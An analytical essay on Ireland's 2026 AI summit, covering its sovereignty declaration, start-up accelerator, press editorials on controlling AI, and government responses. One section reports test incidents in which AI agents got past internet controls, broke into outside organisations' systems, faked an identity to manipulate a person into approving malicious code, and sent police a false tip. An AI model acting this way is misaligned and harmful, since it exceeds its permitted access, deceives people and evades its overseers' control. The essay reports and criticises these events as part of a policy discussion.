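Boran complained that the declaration never defines sovereignty or names the country on which Europe depends, the United States. She thought the vagueness was convenient for Ireland. KPMG's report for the enterprise department counted 72 operational data-centre buildings in the state, with 88% of their computing capacity on nine very large sites. It listed Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Google and Microsoft as examples of operators. The report expressly excluded the risks of foreign ownership or control.

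The location of the buildings doesn't help much either. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. A European customer can keep some control by encrypting its files and holding the keys itself, but an AI system usually has to work on unencrypted data. Ireland also has no AI factory of its own, only an "antenna" that complements the services of factories elsewhere.

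Boran concluded that Ireland was trying to please both sides by signing up to European sovereignty while courting American technology companies. This is a better criticism than the branding charge because it identifies two policies that conflict. Ireland could reasonably want both American employers in Dublin and European alternatives for its hospitals and tax records. But the government would then need to say which dependencies are critical and which it is happy to keep, and the declaration does not specify this.

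Critics can still use a declaration that has no legal force. The next time a department renews a large contract with Microsoft, an opposition politician can quote the minister's signed promise to reduce critical dependencies and ask how the renewal does that.

### The start-up accelerator

The incubator that Carolan mentioned is the Startup Ireland AI Accelerator, a 12-week course for young companies. Enterprise Ireland launched it at the summit, and Dogpatch Labs, a Dublin start-up centre, will run it. Kitson (2026) reported in *Enterprise Ireland announces new start-up accelerator at AI Summit* that it is the first specialist course in a €21 million national programme. Companies will get coaching, introductions to technical experts, customers and investors, and a two-day trip to Paris to meet more of them.

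This has a budget and targets, so it meets the test for policy much more easily than the declaration does. By 2030 the state wants to support 1,000 new start-ups, have women lead 35% of those it supports, and increase by 20% the number of start-ups that reach €1 million in turnover. Reports differ on which programme these targets apply to. Kitson attached them to the AI accelerator, but IrishCentral's *Enterprise Ireland launches Startup Ireland to create 1,000 new businesses* (2026) attached the target of 1,000 to Startup Ireland, the wider initiative that includes the accelerator. The second version is more plausible, because the accelerator could run only about 17 12-week courses back to back in four years, and each would need nearly 60 companies to reach 1,000.

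Two days before the summit, Hosford (2026) reported in *Government plans to back 1,000 new start-ups* that investments under the wider plan would be worth up to €100,000 each. If all 1,000 start-ups received the maximum, the total would be €100 million, nearly five times the budget for the national accelerator programme, though most will presumably get less.

The summit contributed little to any of this except an audience. The government formally established Startup Ireland on 13 October, along with a plan that included a national start-up hub in Dublin and the AI accelerator. Enterprise Ireland could have launched the accelerator with a press release. Saving it for an audience of investors and foreign officials was good publicity, and there is nothing wrong with that, but the accelerator is better evidence that an enterprise policy happened to be ready in October than that the summit produced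 one.

The choice of partners also fits poorly with the declaration. Telecompaper's *New AI accelerator start-up programme launched in Ireland* named twelve of the more than 30 partners, and at least seven of those twelve also had speakers at the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stripe. Eligible start-ups can get a share of over €1 million in potential technology and cloud credits, which are effectively vouchers for the suppliers' services. The credits help founders with no money, but a company that builds its product on one supplier's cloud often finds it expensive to move when they run out. Smyth had promised to reduce this kind of dependency.

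### The case for using a summit to attract investment

The government can fairly answer the branding charge by arguing that attracting AI companies is worthwhile and that somebody has to promote Ireland to them. The Irish Times opinion piece *Ireland can capture the AI dividend while mitigating the risks* (2026), published five days after the summit, said IDA Ireland's role was to work with the 1,800 multinationals already in the country to expand what they do there, and to attract the next generation of AI investment. In March, for example, Anthropic had announced plans for 200 Irish jobs in engineering, operations, sales and compliance.

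The government could easily recover its spending through tax. A single worker on €100,000 pays very roughly €35,000 a year in Irish income tax and social charges. The government would therefore recover the €341,000 within a year if the summit attracted about ten such jobs that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Including the agencies' undisclosed contributions would raise the number of jobs needed, but probably not to an unrealistic level.

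It is hard to show that the summit attracted any investment. Anthropic's 200 jobs don't count, because the company announced them seven months earlier. Companies choose Ireland for its taxes, its workers and its place in the EU, and an executive who already had those reasons might attend the summit at the RDS without changing any plans. IDA Ireland could provide evidence by publishing, in a year or two, which investments began with a meeting at the summit.

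Michael Lohan, IDA Ireland's chief executive, also argued that foreign companies help Irish ones. He said the accelerator would connect start-ups with the agency's network of multinationals, giving them access to expertise, customers and partnerships. This partly answers Carolan's point about golden handcuffs, since a country with more successful companies of its own would depend less on tax from a few American ones. But that would take many years, and some of the best start-ups would probably sell to the multinationals they had met.

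Smyth made a broader case in her speech at the RDS. According to the Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an ‘AI-ready nation’* (2026), she said that benefiting from AI required investment in skills, innovation, infrastructure and adoption, and that governments had an essential role in providing these. She also wanted "responsible and human-centric AI", so that people could enjoy the benefits without "needing to worry" about safety or harms. "AI-ready nation" is a slogan, but the government had already budgeted for training, which is a matter of policy. The promise about safety is much harder to keep, given the DeepMind co-founder's warnings at the same event.

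A summit can promote the host country and still give critics a proper hearing. EU leaders were due to meet in Dublin on 13 November for what António Costa, the president of the European Council, believed would be their first discussion of AI at that level. Carolan reported the day before that the agenda included presentations by the head of the French AI company Mistral and by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Half of the discussion was to cover competitiveness and sovereignty, and the other half risks, safety and international cooperation. The meeting was informal and, like the October summit, could not pass laws. Costa, not the Irish government, had issued the agenda.

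## The Irish Times editorial on who controls AI

On the day of the summit, The Irish Times (2026) published an editorial headlined "The Irish Times view on the AI Summit: who controls the machines?" In the summary under the headline, the paper called the questions raised by AI's acceleration "real, serious and potentially existential". An existential danger is one that threatens humanity's survival or its control over its future. Most of the summit's critics had raised smaller worries.

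The Irish Times appears to have been criticising the state of control over AI rather than the summit, judging by the editorial's headline and standfirst. The headline mentioned the summit, but the standfirst was about how fast the technology was moving, and neither mentioned the guest list, the cost or the dancers.

"Who controls the machines?" could mean which companies or countries have power over AI, or whether anybody can reliably make an AI system follow instructions. A government might deal with the first problem by switching to European suppliers, but a European model that ignores its instructions is no safer than an American one that does the same. Even a perfectly obedient AI would leave a great deal of power with whoever gave it orders. The Irish Times had been writing about both problems for some time.

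### The paper's earlier editorials

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, The Irish Times (2023) ran an editorial headed "time to pause". It began with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's ethical rules for robots, but most of the dangers it listed were ordinary, such as chatbots making mistakes and spreading misinformation. In November, after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, The Irish Times (2023) described the challenges as ranging "from urgent to existential" and called international cooperation vital.

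The leading developers did not pause. Two summits later, when France hosted in February 2025, the headline in The Irish Times (2025) was "tech arms race trumps safety". The newspaper was therefore used to judging these summits by whether they made AI safer, and a summit about competitiveness was unlikely to meet that standard.

The Irish Times (2026) set out its case against self-regulation most fully on 19 April. Anthropic had just given about 40 technology companies access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre told an Oireachtas committee that it had reviewed the technical material Anthropic published, and that the model appeared to be a significant change. But neither the centre nor its counterparts elsewhere in the EU had any wider involvement. According to the editorial, Anthropic's explanation was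 that such a limited release did not have to go through the normal regulatory process.

The Irish Times compared this with finance before 2008, when banks argued that anything more than light regulation would slow economic growth. "Self-regulation has never ended well in the past", it wrote, calling for "a globally co-ordinated system of checks and controls".

The comparison suits Irish readers, whose taxes rescued the country's banks, but it supports a slightly different conclusion. Ireland had a financial regulator before the crash, which made little use of its powers. Formally ending self-regulation would not help much if the new AI regulator were equally timid, or had to rely on whatever the companies chose to publish.

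Another of the paper's own examples complicates its view of companies. In March, The Irish Times (2026) wrote about Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The paper saw the dispute as evidence that governance was falling further behind AI's development. But in that case, the company wanted stricter limits than the government did. People who fear what states will do with AI may not be reassured by a proposal that states write all the rules.

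In its editorial of 17 September, headlined "time for a pause", The Irish Times (2026) returned to that idea, arguing that international agreement on regulation was needed and that "the industry cannot set its own rules". The accompanying photograph showed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for a slowdown. Four days later a column in the business pages, The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), conceded that slowing innovation would be hard "both practically and politically" but called it the right decision.

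It is consistent to distrust the industry and also cite its leaders' warnings. An executive can be right about the danger and still be unable to do much about it alone, because a company that slows down loses ground to its rivals. This competitive pressure is the best argument for an international agreement, even if everyone running an AI company is sincere.

The paper did not oppose using AI. In June, The Irish Times (2026) complained that the Irish state was too slow to prepare for it. The government had stood down its AI Advisory Council and had not yet set up the promised AI Office or a planned "observatory" to monitor the effect on jobs. The Irish Times (2026) had already called the state's response "tentative" in April, when Meta and its contractor Covalen were planning to cut jobs. The June editorial also described applied AI as Ireland's most obvious role, with businesses developing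 commercial uses for the technology there. This was very close to the government's idea for the summit.

The Irish Times wanted Ireland to adopt AI faster and the leading companies to develop it more slowly. These aims are compatible, because a hospital can make better use of today's models without anyone building a more powerful one. They still conflict a little, since the money companies earn from customers helps pay for the next model.

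### The incidents of 2026

By October, real incidents supported the worry about control. Several AI companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal security tests had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents then broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and reached a limited amount of private data. The Chinese business news service Yicai described this case and three that Anthropic had reported the same month, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One model faked an online identity and tried to manipulate a person into approving malicious code. Anthropic found the three cases only when it went back through its test records.

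Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covered four such cases. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic blamed the mistake only partly, judging that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, which presumably means concealment from Anthropic, since faking an identity deceives someone.

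Google had its own case, which The Indian Express reported in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

An incident from another Anthropic test became public a few days before the summit. Claude had to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out some actions but did not mention submitting forms, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it, so detectives spent no time on it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

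Most of these incidents began in security tests, where developers ask models to attack things, and none came close to threatening humanity. Yicai reasonably cautioned that they don't prove AI can launch attacks beyond anyone's control. They are better evidence that the companies did not always know what their models were doing. A developer that learns of a break-in from old records was not in control when it happened, whether the model or the person who set up the test was at fault.

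### What the speakers in Dublin said about the danger

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, told the summit that the year's hacks were "early warning shots" and that worse could follow within a year or two if security did not improve, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He reasoned that the consequences had been mild because the systems were not yet very powerful. The systems are getting more powerful, so the mild consequences so far give little reassurance about future hacks.

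This is a sound argument against complacency, but it doesn't show how bad things will get. Defenders can use better AI too, and companies may fix their tests. Hassabis made a conditional forecast about security, and "potentially existential" was the newspaper's phrase.

He wanted the industry to learn from how people handle dangerous work in biology and nuclear power. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, added that he supported an international body to set safety standards. He imagined a certification process proportionate to the risks that could change quickly as the technology did. But he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar restrictions.

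Hassabis's nuclear comparison could imply outside control of AI companies. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it switches on a reactor, and independent inspectors can order it to stop. If Hassabis had licensing and inspection in mind, he was agreeing with The Irish Times that AI companies can't write their own rules, but not if he meant only that they should adopt good safety habits. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported that he also wanted a balance between regulation and opportunity, which is consistent with either reading.

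Brad Smith of Microsoft was clearer on this point. He called 2026 "sobering", asked for safety brakes on AI as well as new laws, and said some people in the industry needed to get over their allergy to regulation. So not all the executives on the stage were asking governments to leave them alone, though a sceptic might reply that Microsoft can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up can't.

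European commissioner Henna Virkkunen said such incidents undermined trust, The Irish Times reported. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice, warned that people who lost trust in AI would stop using it. He also said the EU could not regulate AI alone, because AI crosses borders.

Losing the public's trust is a real problem, but a different one from losing control of AI, because people might trust a dangerous system or refuse to use a safe one. A commissioner who wants Europe to adopt AI quickly has a reason to worry about public confidence even if the incidents did little harm.

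Of that week's answers to the Irish Times's question about who controls AI, the Commission's came closest to an exercise of control. Zeballos Báez (2026) reported in *Señales de alerta*, an article for the Uruguayan newspaper El País, that the Commission had asked large AI companies for safety reports. By the day after the summit, its AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins. Under the AI Act, a developer of the most advanced models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious failings.

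### Readers and researchers who disagreed

Two days after "time for a pause", The Irish Times printed a letter that rejected the way people were talking about the danger. *AI acceleration* (2026) says that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are machines and "not some sort of disobedient animal that might go rogue".

The correction is useful because "rogue" suggests that a model wanted to escape, and distracts from the person who left a test connected to the internet. But a machine can do something its owner never intended without having wishes. An autopilot that misreads its sensors isn't disobedient, but passengers would still want someone to be able to switch it off.

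Ten days later, another letter in The Irish Times, *Owners and designers of AI agents should be held accountable by law* (2026), insisted that if AI systems are just machines, their creators should accept responsibility for what they do. It put "rogue" in quotation marks. Readers could agree with both letters and still want much stricter regulation.

A third letter, The Irish Times' *AI won't end humanity. We will* (2026), appeared a month after the summit. It argued that people would destroy themselves "well before Skynet gets around to it", referring to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. This makes AI a lesser danger, but it is hardly a reason to think AI is safe.

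Earlier in the year, Anthropic proposed a temporary pause in AI research because of fears that AI could escape human control. Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, whom DATA had announced as a speaker at the Counter Summit, called the proposal a "clever marketing trick" and the warning "misleading and overly exaggerated", according to the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*.

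The suspicion is fair, because a company does flatter its product by calling it dangerously powerful, but it explains the later disclosures less well. When a company admits that its model broke into three organisations, that is poor marketing to businesses that might give the model access to their computers, and it invites questions from a regulator that can fine the company. Birhane's criticism is therefore stronger against general warnings about the future than against the reports of what happened in 2026. It also shows that the summit's critics disagreed about AI, since Birhane firmly opposed the industry's influence but thought the fear of losing control was overblown.

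### The United Nations declaration

The government had given its main answer on control three weeks before the summit, when Taoiseach Micheál Martin endorsed a joint declaration at the UN General Assembly in New York in September. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) printed the declaration, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", in full. "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones. The signatories noted that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

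They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance and call countries together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

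This goes a fair way towards the international agreement that the paper had asked for on 17 September, but it does not include a pause. It is a non-binding statement by the leaders and ministers who signed it, not a General Assembly resolution, although NewsIreland.EU called it a resolution in one place.

The wording is weakest on the most important points. The signatories called for "mandatory" testing but addressed the request to companies, although only a law can make testing mandatory for every company. They asked states to "explore" the new institution, which states could do for years without creating it.

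The printed list had signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Singapore, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, were missing, and so were Britain and France. The declaration was open to others, but without the United States and China it can't do much to slow the race that worried The Irish Times. The countries that signed buy a lot of AI and could jointly refuse to buy models that haven't been independently tested, but the declaration doesn't commit them to do so.

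Signing was easy for Martin, but it put Ireland on record as wanting independent testing of products made by companies it badly wants to keep. The Dublin Declaration that his government launched in October was more about reducing Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. Spain signed the first but not the second, so governments evidently saw them as different issues.

### The Cabinet committee

At home, the government's answer was a Cabinet committee on AI, which The Irish Times reported Martin would propose on 13 October. By early December the government did not seem to have published the committee's powers, membership or any account of its work. Irish Cabinet committees normally meet in private and prepare decisions for the full government, so this one may have been active without the public knowing. It almost certainly can't fine a company or block a model's release by itself.

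A committee could still be useful, because no single department is responsible for AI. The enterprise department courts the companies, while other ministers are responsible for schools, policing and cybersecurity. Somebody has to settle their disagreements. With the Taoiseach as chair, officials would also find it harder to neglect the subject.

The committee would have little influence over the danger described in the editorial, and that influence would be mostly indirect, through Ireland's voice in the EU and at the UN. Microsoft estimated in September that 49.9% of working-age people in Ireland used AI, the third-highest rate in the world, but American companies develop most of the models they use. The committee could do more about the complaint The Irish Times made in June, by making sure that Ireland's AI Office has the staff and expertise to question those companies.
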